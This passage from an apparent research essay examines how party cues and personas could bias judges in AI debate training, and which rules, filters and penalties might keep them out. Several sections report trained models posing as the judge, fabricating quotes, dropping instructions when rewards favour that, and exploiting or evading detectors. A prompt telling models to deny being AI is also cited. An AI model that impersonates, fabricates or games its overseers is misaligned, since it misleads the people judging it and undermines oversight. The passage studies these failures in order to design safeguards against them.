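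Personas had a more favourable effect in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*. When Rahman and colleagues gave GPT-4o the demographic details, politics and COVID-19 beliefs of their human participants, it was right up to 78.5% of the time. Without a persona, GPT-4o was right 69.8% of the time and Qwen2.5-7B 70.7%, close to the human judges' 70.1%. These results may differ from Carro and colleagues' because only the mistaken beliefs about technology pointed clearly to the wrong answer.

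The personas didn't make GPT-4o judge more like the people it was imitating. After debates, its verdicts matched theirs 66.1% of the time with a persona and 67.9% without one. Some agreement would occur by chance, because two judges who are both usually right will often give the same answer. If a judge who is right 78.5% of the time and one who is right 70.1% of the time make unrelated errors, they should agree in

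0.785 × 0.701 + 0.215 × 0.299 ≈ 61%

of cases. The corresponding figure for the default judge is 58%. The default judge therefore beat chance by about 10 points and the persona judge by only 5.

### Why a model playing a Republican is not a Republican

A persona that follows its party may be reproducing descriptions of partisans from the model's training text. It has no social ties or party loyalty of its own, so its behaviour can't show whether real Republicans follow endorsements out of loyalty or because the endorsements are informative. Models without a persona are no better as substitutes for people. In *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, Pate, He and colleagues (2026) gave ten such models the materials from four experiments on political opinion, including some with party endorsements. No model's responses correlated strongly and positively with the human responses,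 and several models often declined to answer.

Where personas do resemble voters, the resemblance can go out of date. Yeste and colleagues compared their personas with 48 monthly surveys of the Spanish public. Left, centre and right personas ranked the three leaders in the same order as the matching groups of voters in all 23 surveys up to June 2024, when the model's knowledge ends. The right persona's ranking matched that of right-wing voters in only 4 of the 20 surveys since January 2025, as Abascal gained on Feijóo. A model playing a rural Republican could likewise follow the positions her party held when the model's training data ended, and the party may not have had a position on data-centre permits by then.

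## Public opinion on new AI policy questions and the pull of party positions

Many voters have no settled view on data-centre permits either. In a December 2025 Navigator Research poll, 36% of Americans supported building a data centre in their own community, 32% opposed it and 32% were unsure. A debate judge from that public may hold a weak opinion, know few details, and be unable to tell whether permits are a Republican or a Democratic idea. All three should make her rely more on a party's endorsement.

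### Why a weak opinion moves further

Suppose a judge's support for the permit bill is m on the seven-point scale. She knows that full study might change her mind, and u is the standard deviation of where she might end up. She treats her party's endorsement as a second estimate, e, with its own standard deviation, v. If both errors follow bell curves, Bayes' rule moves her support to

m + w(e − m), where w = u² / (u² + v²).

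Say she starts at 3.5, the endorsement points to 5.5, and v is 2 (the numbers are invented):

| Her uncertainty (u) | Weight on the endorsement (w) | New support |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6% | 3.6 |
| 1.0 | 20% | 3.9 |
| 1.5 | 36% | 4.2 |
| 2.0 | 50% | 4.5 |

A judge who had argued about permits for years might be in the first row and still vote no after the endorsement. The same endorsement would move a judge past the midpoint if she were in the third row, as she might be if she had first heard of permits this morning.

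Because she is uncertain, she also responds more to arguments. If the opponent produces a tariff that she treats as an estimate of 2.5 with a standard deviation of 1, her support falls from 4.2 to 3.2. Support from the judge in the first row falls only from 3.6 to 3.4.

A party's leaders may also understand a new issue poorly. If that raises v from 2 to 4, the judge in the third row should move only to about 3.7 and would still vote no. The argument from novelty therefore holds only if her own uncertainty grows by more than the uncertainty she attaches to her party, or if she overlooks how little the party knows.

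### Taxes, preschools and a new vaccine

In the study that included the sales tax, Chong and Mullinix used three policies that differed in how easily people could tell the liberal side from the conservative side. Democrats had the most trouble identifying the liberal side of the sales tax question, and Republicans had similar trouble with preschool funding. Both recognized cutting unemployment benefits as the conservative position, and party cues had less influence on that issue. Republicans accepted whichever preschool policy their party backed until they learned which groups and values were at stake.

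A policy can thus be ambiguous to one party's supporters and obvious to the other's, so a Republican endorsement might sway Republican judges in a debate where a Democratic endorsement would have little effect on Democratic judges. But three policies are too few to separate the effect of ambiguity from that of their other differences. People may, for example, feel more strongly about unemployment benefits than about preschools.

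Party positions can also sway people on familiar issues, such as the federal deficit. Under George W. Bush, Democrats were more likely than Republicans to call cutting the deficit a top priority. Republicans became more worried than Democrats once Barack Obama took office, and the pattern began to reverse again under Donald Trump. Polls like these can't prove that voters were following their leaders, but it is hard to think of another reason for both parties to switch at each change of president.

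*Explaining Partisan Polarization in Vaccine Attitudes* (2026) reports an experiment on a new vaccine, about which people could not yet have had a specific opinion. Some American adults read information about it, and others read misinformation. Two more groups read the misinformation followed by a correction from either Democratic or Republican leaders. The misinformation made people think the vaccine was more harmful, with no significant difference between the parties. The correction reduced that belief only when it came from the reader's own party, and did so about equally for Democrats and Republicans.

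This result is discouraging for a debater who has to correct a false claim by quoting the other party's leaders. It also conflicts with the earlier experiments on death panels and climate change, in which Democrats responded well to Republicans. One possible reason is that vaccines were already a partisan subject by 2026, even though this particular vaccine was new. The experiment did not test a correction from a non-partisan source, which an AI debater could usually supply, or include a familiar vaccine for comparison.

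Party positions also moved opinion on an invented trade agreement in two survey experiments by Ma and Miles (2025), which randomised where the parties stood. People supported the agreement less when they read that their own party opposed it or that the other party supported it, and they were also more likely to look for further information. A debate can provide that information, so a hostile cue might do less damage there than in a survey.

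None of these experiments varied how strong people's opinions were beforehand. Researchers could do this by inventing a policy, giving a random half of the participants a week to read about it, and then showing everyone the endorsement. If the argument from novelty is right, the endorsement should have a larger effect on the half who didn't get that week.

### How partisan AI policy was in 2026

Most Americans in both parties are uneasy about the pace of AI. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports a September poll of 2,140 adults in which 64% said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. Democrats were 22 points more likely than Republicans to say "too fast". An Economist poll by YouGov (2026), about four months earlier, found a 5-point gap on a similar question. The two polls differ in sample and wording as well as date, so the larger gap isn't good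 evidence that the parties moved apart over the summer.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* reports that majorities of both parties thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. The center surveyed 1,330 adults in February and March 2026. Its *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the detailed results, which also cover data centres and whether Washington or the states should lead on regulation. The Star-Telegram's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?* describes a June poll on formal government review of the most advanced models before their wide release.

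Among AI policy questions, the Republican president has taken his clearest position on federal pre-emption, which would stop states from passing their own AI laws. For its *Poll*, the Institute for Family Studies asked voters in November 2025 about adding pre-emption to the annual defence bill.

| View | Democrats | Republicans | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is developing too fast | 76% | 54% | AP-NORC |
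| AI is advancing too quickly | 71% | 66% | YouGov |
| The government has done too little to regulate AI | 77% | 53% | Annenberg Public Policy Center |
| The federal government should take the lead | 57% | 48% | Annenberg Public Policy Center |
| Opposes new data centres in own area | 57% | 38% | Annenberg Public Policy Center |
| Supports a formal review of advanced models | 76% | 64% | Star-Telegram |
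| Opposes pre-emption in the defence bill | 70% | 43% | Institute for Family Studies |

*The last row compares people who voted for Kamala Harris with people who voted for Donald Trump in 2024.*

The parties differ on every question, but mostly in what share of each holds the more popular view. The Annenberg researchers also asked whether Harris would have handled eight issues better than Trump. On regulating AI, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans said she would. That 65-point gap was the smallest of the eight, and the researchers suggest that AI may be too new for party lines to have formed. There is some reason to doubt this, because the gap on lowering drug prices, a much older issue, was 66 points.

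Opinion on local data centres looks less settled. In Navigator's December poll, Republican supporters outnumbered opponents by 15 points. A few months later, Annenberg found Republican opponents ahead by 10 points, although its question had a neutral option, which 34% of Republicans chose. Ipsos' *Where Republicans and Democrats stand on AI data centers* also found that Republicans were more likely to oppose data centres than to support them, though they were more supportive than Democrats.

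Voters in both parties are more willing to accept a data centre when it comes with AI safety rules. The AI Policy Institute's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached* reports a June poll of 1,007 likely voters. In it, 63% of Democrats and 48% of Republicans would have barred a data centre that came with no AI-specific rules, while 72% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans would have accepted a local one with safeguards. A debater arguing for permits could fairly present them as a condition for building, which seems more popular in both parties than unconditional support or a ban.

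### What a president's position might add

Trump voters opposed pre-emption in the November poll by 43% to 25%, with 32% unsure. They were twice as likely as Harris voters to be unsure, and a cue should move unsure voters most easily.

Barber and Pope's experiment allows a rough guess at how far Trump's support could move his voters on pre-emption. On the experiment's scale from −1 to 1, his stated position moved Republicans by 0.15 or 0.24, depending on its direction. Trump voters' average view of pre-emption on the same scale was −0.18, so a cue of the same size would bring it to between −0.03 and 0.06, close to an even split. Citing the president's support in a debate before Trump voters could therefore make a losing position competitive, if they hadn't already taken his view into account.

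In December 2025, Trump signed an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court (CSIS, *Targeting State AI Laws Undermines, Rather than Advances, U.S. Technology Leadership*). *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge*, published on security writer Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security, argues that Trump's actions had clarified where each political camp stood. Many people had probably heard his position by the next spring. Yet in May 2026, Politico's *Poll* still found Republicans divided over his AI plans and Trump voters sceptical of letting the industry develop without government safeguards, which suggests that even a prominent position from a party's leader doesn't settle a new question quickly.

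These polls can't isolate the effect of the president's name. In a December 2025 poll, the advocacy group Demand Progress (2025) told Democrats that Trump and some congressional Republicans were behind the pre-emption bill, then asked what Democratic leaders should do about it. Every Democrat who got that question was told who was behind the bill, so there was no comparison group.

No published experiment appears to have randomised a party's endorsement of an AI policy. The nearest is *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024), which examines whether people become more supportive of a moratorium on AI after reading that one of the parties had used AI deceptively. A newer experiment, registered as *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization*, changes how participants think of themselves by asking them to reflect on an identity, such as their economic one, before they state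 their views on AI policies. Neither experiment varies which party backs the policy.

In *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, Toscano and Stone (2026) surveyed almost 6,200 Americans, most of them in Republican-led states, and showed them quotations about AI without the speakers' names. Forty-four percent agreed with a statement by Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, that AI works "against the working man", and 35% agreed with one by David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, who wanted to remove red tape so that American companies could win. The survey could easily be turned into the missing experiment by showing a random half of the respondents the speakers' names and parties, which would measure how these labels affect agreement. The results would be especially informative because the two Republicans take opposing positions.

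### When a party has no single position

The best counterargument to the worry about novelty is that a debater has no party endorsement to report when the party is divided, as Hawley and Sacks illustrate. *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*, by Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues, reports that the Senate voted 99 to 1 in 2025 to strike a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from Trump's tax and spending bill, and that 17 Republican governors had opposed the moratorium. A debater who told a Republican judge that "the Republican position" was to block state laws would be exaggerating, and the opponent could cite the governors' opposition.

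Even when Republicans are divided on a policy, debaters can still quote individual Republicans. One side can accurately cite the president and the other a governor. If the judge finds the two equally credible, the cues cancel out and only use up words. If she admires the president much more than the governor, the debater assigned to the president's side has an advantage unrelated to the arguments.

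Debaters can also choose which accurate poll result to cite. A debater defending pre-emption could say that 48% of Republicans want the federal government to take the lead on AI, against 15% who prefer the states, while an opponent could say that Trump voters oppose pre-emption by 43% to 25%. Both statements are accurate, because someone can want Washington to lead without wanting it to block state laws. Exaggeration is easier to catch than selective citation. In the Annenberg survey, more Republicans opposed local data centres than supported them, but "most Republicans oppose them" would be false, since 38% did.

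Debaters can still use party cues when the parties agree. A debater arguing for a formal review of advanced models could tell any judge that majorities of both parties support it, without knowing the judge's party. This would favour the same side in every debate on the question. That side might deserve the advantage if the public has good reasons for its view, but a judge who defers to the majority adds no judgment of her own.

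Party leaders may have little authority on AI. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% of adults trusted the Democrats more to handle AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) add in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that only about half of each party's supporters thought their party was better equipped. In Lupia and McCubbins's model, speakers can't persuade listeners who consider them uninformed. But people may still follow a party they don't rate highly, so these figures suggest, but don't prove, that party cues are weaker on AI.

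### Supplying the missing party line

When no party has taken a position on a proposal, a debater can link it to an issue already associated with a party. Ortutay and Sanders report that Republicans are more likely than Democrats to want AI policy to prioritise economic growth and competition with China, while Democrats care more about environmental harm. Requiring permits for data centres touches on all three. A supporter could tell a Democrat that the requirement protects groundwater, while an opponent could tell a Republican that it helps China.

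Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, describe politicians and lobbyists using "subsystem shopping" with early AI laws. This means choosing the established policy area, such as insurance or criminal justice, where a new proposal will meet the least resistance. They surveyed 129 state legislators in 44 states and studied how AI laws passed in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois between 2019 and 2022. Sponsors kept support from both parties partly by relying on academics and avoiding areas where the parties already fought.

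One study of lawmaking identifies four things that can make a new issue partisan: how people define the problem, which policy tools they propose, who takes part, and which policy area the issue falls under. A debater can adjust all four in a few sentences. The study's evidence comes from only about 2% of the legislators contacted and from laws that passed, so it probably overstates how easily sponsors avoided a party fight. Sponsors also wanted to calm partisan feeling, whereas a debater rewarded for winning might prefer to provoke it.

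Borwein, Magistro and Alvarez found that many people see AI as a threat to consumers and workers, and that these beliefs line up with party preferences. They conclude that these divisions "can be easily channeled toward politics." But shared values could produce the same alignment without any cue from leaders. *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) found that supporters of the Democrats and of Germany's Greens favored AI content moderation more than others did, which could also reflect either shared values or cues from leaders.

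### Verdicts from before and after the parties divide

According to *Explaining Partisan Polarization in Vaccine Attitudes*, the partisan gap in attitudes to vaccines grew substantially over the 2010s. Some attitudes to AI have shifted faster. Axios (2026) reports that OpenAI's reputation score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026.

Jones has surveyed 11 Americans every day since April 2024, so he can date one of these changes more closely (*Support for AI Development*, 2024, since updated). Republicans' average support for developing AI has exceeded Democrats' since December 2024, the month after Republicans won the presidency and both houses of Congress. Jones suggests that people may trust a powerful technology more when their own party governs. If so, the gap could reverse after another election, as it did with the deficit. His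 daily samples are tiny and come from an online panel, so the exact month is less certain than the trend.

Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* reports that in February 2026, Democrats were more doubtful than Republicans that the US government could regulate AI effectively, reversing the earlier pattern. A debater's argument for leaving AI to federal regulators may therefore persuade fewer Democratic judges than the same argument would have two years earlier.

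A training set that mixes verdicts from different years could hide such changes. Suppose that 55% of judges in each party vote for permits before the parties take positions, and that 70% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans do afterwards. With equal numbers from each party, the average is 55% both times. But a debater that can choose its side would now benefit from knowing the judge's party, which would not have helped it earlier. It would win 65% of its debates by arguing for permits to Democrats and against them to Republicans.

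A reward model trained to predict human verdicts, using only data from before voters divided by party, would keep rewarding debaters as though party didn't matter. That might be an advantage if the later division came from party loyalty, and a fault if voters had learned something about permits in the meantime.

Collecting verdicts early avoids established party lines, but judges' opinions are weakest then, so an exaggerated or invented endorsement could sway them most. Organisers could date each verdict and show a fixed set of transcripts to new judges every few months. If electricity bills had risen since the last round, Republicans' and Democrats' verdicts should usually shift in the same direction. If their verdicts moved apart soon after party leaders took sides, a party cue would be the more likely cause, even though the transcripts never mentioned a party.

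## Rules that forbid debaters an identity, and whether they can be enforced

Organisers could try to keep party cues out of debates with a persona rule. The rule could forbid debaters to claim membership of a group, name parties or politicians, quote people for their affiliation, or use partisan vocabulary. These four versions are listed from easiest to hardest to enforce. Stricter versions also remove more information that a judge could reasonably use.

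### Claims of membership

"As a fellow Republican" is false whenever a language model writes it, so banning it withholds no true information from the judge. Another language model could probably catch most such claims, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 did well at a similar task in *RealityTest* (2026), a benchmark of whether AI systems admit to being AI. It sorted replies into clear admissions, evasions and claims to be human. On 305 replies that people had also sorted, its labels closely matched theirs, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.90 (0 is the agreement expected by chance, and 1 is perfect).

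A debater could get round the rule by writing about "our wells" or "those of us who pay these bills", which implies that it lives in the county. Organisers could prevent this by barring debaters from writing about themselves at all, including with "we" and "our". Debaters could still make the full case for permits without those words.

Training can lead a model to claim a false identity without being asked to. When Kenton and colleagues trained a solver without a critic, it began adding comments in which it posed as the judge or the critic. These comments appeared in about 90% of its answers 30% of the way through training, and in almost all of them by 60%. A solver trained against a critic did not do this, so having an opponent may discourage the crudest impersonation. A human judge might have recognized the impersonation anyway.

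### Names of parties and politicians

A list of banned names would catch "Republican" and "Trump" but miss "the governor's allies" or a bill number that local voters associate with its sponsor. Some questions also need an exemption, because debaters can't sensibly discuss a plan to redraw electoral districts without naming the parties.

This rule would also remove true endorsements. How much that matters depends on how well the judge can do without them. Take the earlier judge, who starts at even odds and whose party endorses 80% of the bills that serve her and 30% of those that don't. Suppose the arguments in a debate point her to the right verdict some share of the time, and that their errors are unrelated to the party's:

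| Arguments alone | Arguments and endorsement, weighed by Bayes' rule | Always following the party |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | 75% |
| 60% | 75% | 75% |
| 70% | 75% | 75% |
| 80% | 80% | 75% |
| 90% | 90% | 75% |

*Share of verdicts that serve the judge. The last column assumes she votes against any bill her party doesn't endorse.*

When the arguments are right 80% of the time, they multiply or divide a careful judge's odds by 4. An endorsement multiplies the odds by 2.7 and its absence divides them by 3.5, so neither can overturn the conclusion she drew from the arguments. Banning party names then doesn't reduce her accuracy, and it helps a loyal judge who would otherwise have ignored the arguments. If the arguments are right only 60% of the time, the ban lowers both judges' accuracy by 15 percentage points. Nobody can measure how often the arguments on the permit question are right, so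 it is hard to know whether the ban would help.

### Quotations chosen for affiliation

US courts have a similar rule for witnesses. Rule 610 of the Federal Rules of Evidence bars lawyers from using a witness's religious beliefs to attack or support the witness's credibility. According to the advisory committee's note, the rule doesn't exclude evidence of interest or bias. For example, a lawyer may show that a witness belongs to a church that is a party to the lawsuit.

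Under the same distinction, a debater in the permit debate could not call the county commissioner a Republican but could mention that he owns land beside the proposed site. The judge would still learn that a data-centre developer was supporting permits against his own financial interest, but not that a commissioner was breaking with his party.

To enforce a rule against identity cues, a referee has to judge why a detail is there. If a debater quotes a commissioner on power lines and names his party, the referee could delete the party and ask whether the quotation now gives less reason to believe its claim. Reasonable referees will sometimes disagree, and a debater can still signal shared identity by mentioning that the commissioner raises cattle or teaches Sunday school. Trial lawyers also look for gaps in rules, but an AI debater in training can try thousands of versions and learn from each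 verdict.

Deleting every name and personal detail would stop this, but then nobody could check the quotations. Checking matters because the critic routinely made up direct quotes when Kenton and colleagues deliberately weakened their judge. One solution is to give the full source to the opponent and the referee, and show the judge only the speaker's relevant expertise and interests.

### Vocabulary

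A ban on partisan vocabulary has no natural boundary, because even ordinary terms such as "tax increase" and "oil company" are each much more common in one party's speeches. Software such as Tam's detector of partisan tweets could score a transcript, but a cutoff strict enough to flag "hard-working ratepayers" might also flag a plain argument about property rights. If debaters had to avoid everything that sounded Republican, they would have to drop some arguments that Republicans find convincing for good reasons.

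A debater could respond by finding partisan phrases that the software doesn't recognise. Even perfectly neutral wording wouldn't change the judge's beliefs about the model's slant.

### A leakage test

Text that reads as neutral can still reveal a party, so organisers need to test it. A debater could write the case for permits several hundred times, half for a Republican judge and half for a Democratic one. Another model would rewrite every version in neutral language, and a classifier trained on other rewritten cases would guess which kind of judge each text was for. Accuracy reliably above 50%, the rate expected by chance, would show that party cues had survived the rewriting. The debater must argue the same side throughout, because on a question such as federal pre-emption the position itself suggests a party, however it is worded.

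If the classifier beats chance, the signal might be in the wording or in the choice of arguments, such as stressing property rights to Republicans and groundwater to Democrats. Researchers could tell these apart by reducing each text to a bare list of its claims and testing the classifier on those. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Text | Correct guesses |
|---|---|
| Original | 90% |
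| Party names removed | 80% |
| Rewritten in neutral language | 65% |
| List of claims only | 63% |

In this example, rewriting has removed nearly all the signal that came from wording. The remaining signal comes from the choice of arguments. A rule could remove that only by telling debaters what to argue, but hiding the judge's identity would at least remove their reason to choose different arguments for judges of different parties.

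Researchers would need about 780 texts to have an 80% chance of detecting a leak as small as a true success rate of 55%. They should also test texts as long as real debates, because weak signals add up over a longer text. If rewriting cut the share of Republican-leaning phrases in the earlier example from 55% to 52%, then after 60 phrases the probability that the speaker was a Republican would be 0.55 instead of 0.77. It would take about 400 phrases to get back to 0.77. Limiting the length of a debater's text therefore also limits how much it can reveal.

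Partisan readers should take the test as well. They might recognise a local rancher's name or a line from a hymn that the classifier would miss. The classifier may pick up patterns that no person notices, which probably wouldn't affect a human judge but could affect a language model acting as judge. A leak that readers can detect may still not change any votes, so the test complements but can't replace the mirrored experiment on verdicts.

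### Instructions and the rewards that override them

The simplest way to enforce a persona rule is to put it in the debater's instructions. *RealityTest* gives some idea of how much an instruction about identity can change a model's answers. Its researchers asked 784 people in 49 countries how they would find out whether they were talking to an AI, then put the direct questions to 17 text models and six speech models playing roles such as a bank's customer service agent. The text models identified themselves as AI between 8% and 92% of the time. According to AISI's *RealityTest* summary, adding the sentence "Never say you are AI" cut the rate to between 3% and 27% in the models tested with it. Claude Opus's rate fell from nearly 90% to below 5%.

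That sentence instructed models to hide that they were AIs, while a persona rule would forbid them to invent an identity. The benchmark also measures whether models admit to being AIs, which a debate judge already knows, and it doesn't measure claims about party. Its methods are still useful for testing a persona rule. The phrasing of the question explained more of the variation among text models' replies (26%) than the choice of model did (18%), so a few standard questions would be a poor test. Only 31% of the participants' questions were directly about being an AI, and others were indirect, such as "Are you married?" If judges can question the debaters, a test should include similar questions, such as whether a debater has ever lived in the county.

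The *RealityTest* models had nothing to gain from disobeying, whereas a debater in training may gain from it. Kenton and colleagues gave some critics an "Honest Broker" instruction, under which they were to confirm correct solutions and misleading the judge counted as failure. They told other critics to present the strongest evidence against the solution. Critics often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end, when both instructions had led to the same aggressive nitpicking. Rewards could also override a bad instruction. Solvers told to give wrong answers learned to give right ones because right answers won.

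Debaters would therefore probably stop following an instruction to avoid party cues if the cues helped them win. They might follow it for longer than critics followed the Honest Broker instruction, because an honest critic gave up most of its reward whenever it confirmed a correct solution, while a debater that left out an endorsement might lose only a few percentage points.

### Filters, rewriting and objections

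A filter that deletes forbidden sentences before the judge reads them works whether or not the debater cooperates. During training, it also removes the incentive to break the rules, since a deleted sentence wins no votes and still counts toward the word limit. The filter works best on party names and claims of membership. Deleting a quotation or loaded wording often also removes a fact about the power lines.

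Having a neutral model rewrite the transcript keeps more of the facts, but it gives that model influence over both cases. It might turn "foot the bill" into "pay" for one side and leave the other side's vivid phrases alone. Organisers could let each debater check that none of its claims were lost. They could also compare how judges who support neither party decide the original and rewritten debates. If rewriting consistently helped one side with those judges, it would probably be changing the strength of the arguments as well as removing party cues.

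The opponent may catch signals that a filter misses, such as the bill number that locals associate with a party, but it also has a reason to object to everything. Critics in the mathematics experiments learned to complain about ambiguities in the problem's wording, such as whether numbers had to be real, and this occasionally won them some of the judge's votes. Objecting in front of the judge also draws her attention to the cue. It would be better to send objections to a referee who has no vote on the bill, and to penalize debaters for objections that fail.

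### Penalties and word limits

Training can penalize a breach without changing the verdict. Kenton and colleagues told critics to stay within 50, 100 or 150 words and reduced their reward in proportion to any excess, while the judge still decided only whether the solution was correct. With a similar penalty in the permit debate, a debater that posed as a Republican could lose some reward and still win the verdict, so the verdict would remain informative about permits.

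The word limits stopped critics from winning by length alone, which is the best evidence that restricting debaters can protect a judge. But Kenton and colleagues note that a critic with so few words may be unable to explain a subtle error clearly. At 150 words, critics became more aggressive, using bold text and emphatic language, and sometimes dominated the game, although the solver's accuracy held up. A different restriction, making a solver without a critic write in short numbered steps, lowered the solver's peak accuracy and made it exploit the judge more severely.

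A program can count words without error, but no program can identify party cues that reliably. Suppose a cue raises a debater's chance of winning by g. A detector catches a share d of the texts that contain the cue and wrongly flags a share f of those that don't. A penalty P makes the cue unprofitable if

P(d − f) > g.

For the 8-point gain in the earlier example, with invented error rates, the penalties would be:

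| What the rule forbids | Breaches caught (d) | Clean texts flagged (f) | Penalty needed | Average cost to a debater that complies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims of membership | 95% | 1% | 0.09 | 0.001 |
| Names of parties and politicians | 98% | 3% | 0.08 | 0.003 |
| Quotations chosen for affiliation | 70% | 20% | 0.16 | 0.03 |
| Partisan vocabulary | 60% | 40% | 0.40 | 0.16 |

*A certain win is worth a reward of 1.*

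Under the vocabulary rule, a debater that complies still loses, on average, twice as much to false alarms as the cue would have gained it. It would learn to avoid whatever triggers them, which could include any mention of property rights. Training also tends to lower the detection rate, d, because the breaches that survive are the ones the detector misses. Once d falls to the false-alarm rate, f, no penalty is large enough to deter breaches. Organisers should therefore check the trained debater with a second detector that was not used in training, because the first can show only that the debater has learned to satisfy it.

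### What existing neutrality tests measure

AI developers already test their models for political neutrality. According to Fortune (2025), Anthropic, which develops Claude, wants it to treat opposing views with equal depth, engagement and quality of analysis. Anthropic tests this with pairs of requests on the same topic from opposing political perspectives. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) reports that the test's score also accounts for how often a model refuses to answer, and that Anthropic acknowledges there is no agreed definition of political bias.

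A debater could pass an even-handedness test by writing equally good cases for and against permits, even if both were full of party cues. The test compares how a model treats two sides, whereas a persona rule limits what it may say for either. The paired method would still help check whether a debater cites parties more often when arguing for one side.

A grader checking for equal treatment can miss a weak answer. In Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 regraded 250 prompts that Claude had graded. GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of responses as even-handed when one of them, though helpful and neutral in tone, had not done what the user asked. A model that rewrote a strong argument into a bland one might likewise pass a neutrality check.

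OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* describes a test of ChatGPT's written answers, starting with US English. The test excludes web search because separate systems retrieve and select the sources. This exclusion matters for debate because a debater can signal a party by whom it chooses to quote.

A US executive order of July 2025, published in the Federal Register as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and "neutral, nonpartisan tools". Developers may not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them. They can meet the visibility condition by disclosing documents such as the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives. Because the order targets hidden partisanship, it would probably allow a debater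 that an organiser openly asked to argue like a Republican.

Guidance on the order relies heavily on paperwork. Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, told agencies to request an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model or its data, guidance for users and a way to report violations. Results from paired-prompt tests are optional. The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) went further with a contract clause that requires bias testing, including prompt pairs where feasible, and lets the department withhold payment for breaches that a contractor fails to fix. But the clause covers a model's default behaviour, "absent a user's explicit request for a particular perspective", and assigning a debater a side is such a request.

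The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing for much of the government, has struggled to settle on a neutrality standard. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026), in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, report that a March draft called on contractors to make "commercial efforts" to ensure neutrality, while a June draft required them to ensure it. The June draft also allowed unannounced tests with benchmarks contractors would not see in advance. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that the version issued that autumn dropped the ban on embedding "partisan or ideological judgments". The autumn version calls for "reasonable efforts" towards factual answers, though the government may still test for "unsolicited ideological content".

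Contractors had objected to the earlier wording, so the retreat may have had more to do with what they would sign than with what anyone could enforce. Other agencies have kept the original language. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, reports that on 20 October the Pentagon issued contract templates based on the order's principles. The most useful idea in these rules for debate organisers is probably the undisclosed benchmark, which serves the same purpose as a detector kept out of training.

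### Banning party cues or disclosing them in full

When a rule removes party labels, people may rely more on other cues. *Teams Without Uniforms* (Schaffner, Streb and Wright, 2001) compared US state and local elections with and without party labels on the ballot. Without labels, voters relied less on party and more on other cues, particularly incumbency.

Voters who can't see party labels can fall back on incumbency, which is at least some evidence of a candidate's experience. Debate judges have no incumbent, so they might rely on which side wrote more, which spoke first, or which one they think the model prefers. The length of a speech is almost no evidence about the question being debated. A ban on party cues could therefore leave verdicts no better founded than before, and organisers should check whether judges respond more strongly to length and order once the labels are gone.

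The alternative is for organisers, rather than debaters, to give the judge a full list of where the parties, legislators and main interest groups stand. This prevents debaters from selectively searching for the one supporter out of ten. The list should be complete even if it is lopsided. If nine Republican legislators out of ten support the bill, quoting one on each side would suggest a division that hardly exists.

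However, disclosure doesn't stop judges from following their party out of loyalty. Readers in Robison's study still followed their party after seeing arguments on both sides. A complete list might strengthen the cue by showing that the party is united.

Organisers could combine the two approaches by asking the judge to vote twice. She would first read a debate without party cues and vote, and this vote would determine the debaters' reward. She would then see the full list and vote again, and the second vote would count as her decision on the bill. Debaters would gain nothing in training from citing a party, while the judge could still use a true endorsement. Organisers could also compare her two votes to measure how much the list influenced her.

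This design is most attractive for the lower-risk rules against claims of membership and party names, which organisers can enforce with a filter before the first vote. Training would still suffer somewhat when arguments alone are a poor guide, because the first verdicts would then be less accurate than the second. The design also works only if the judge doesn't already know where the parties stand. A Republican who had followed the news about pre-emption would know the president's position before reading the debate, and neither a filter nor a rewrite could make her first vote independent of it.
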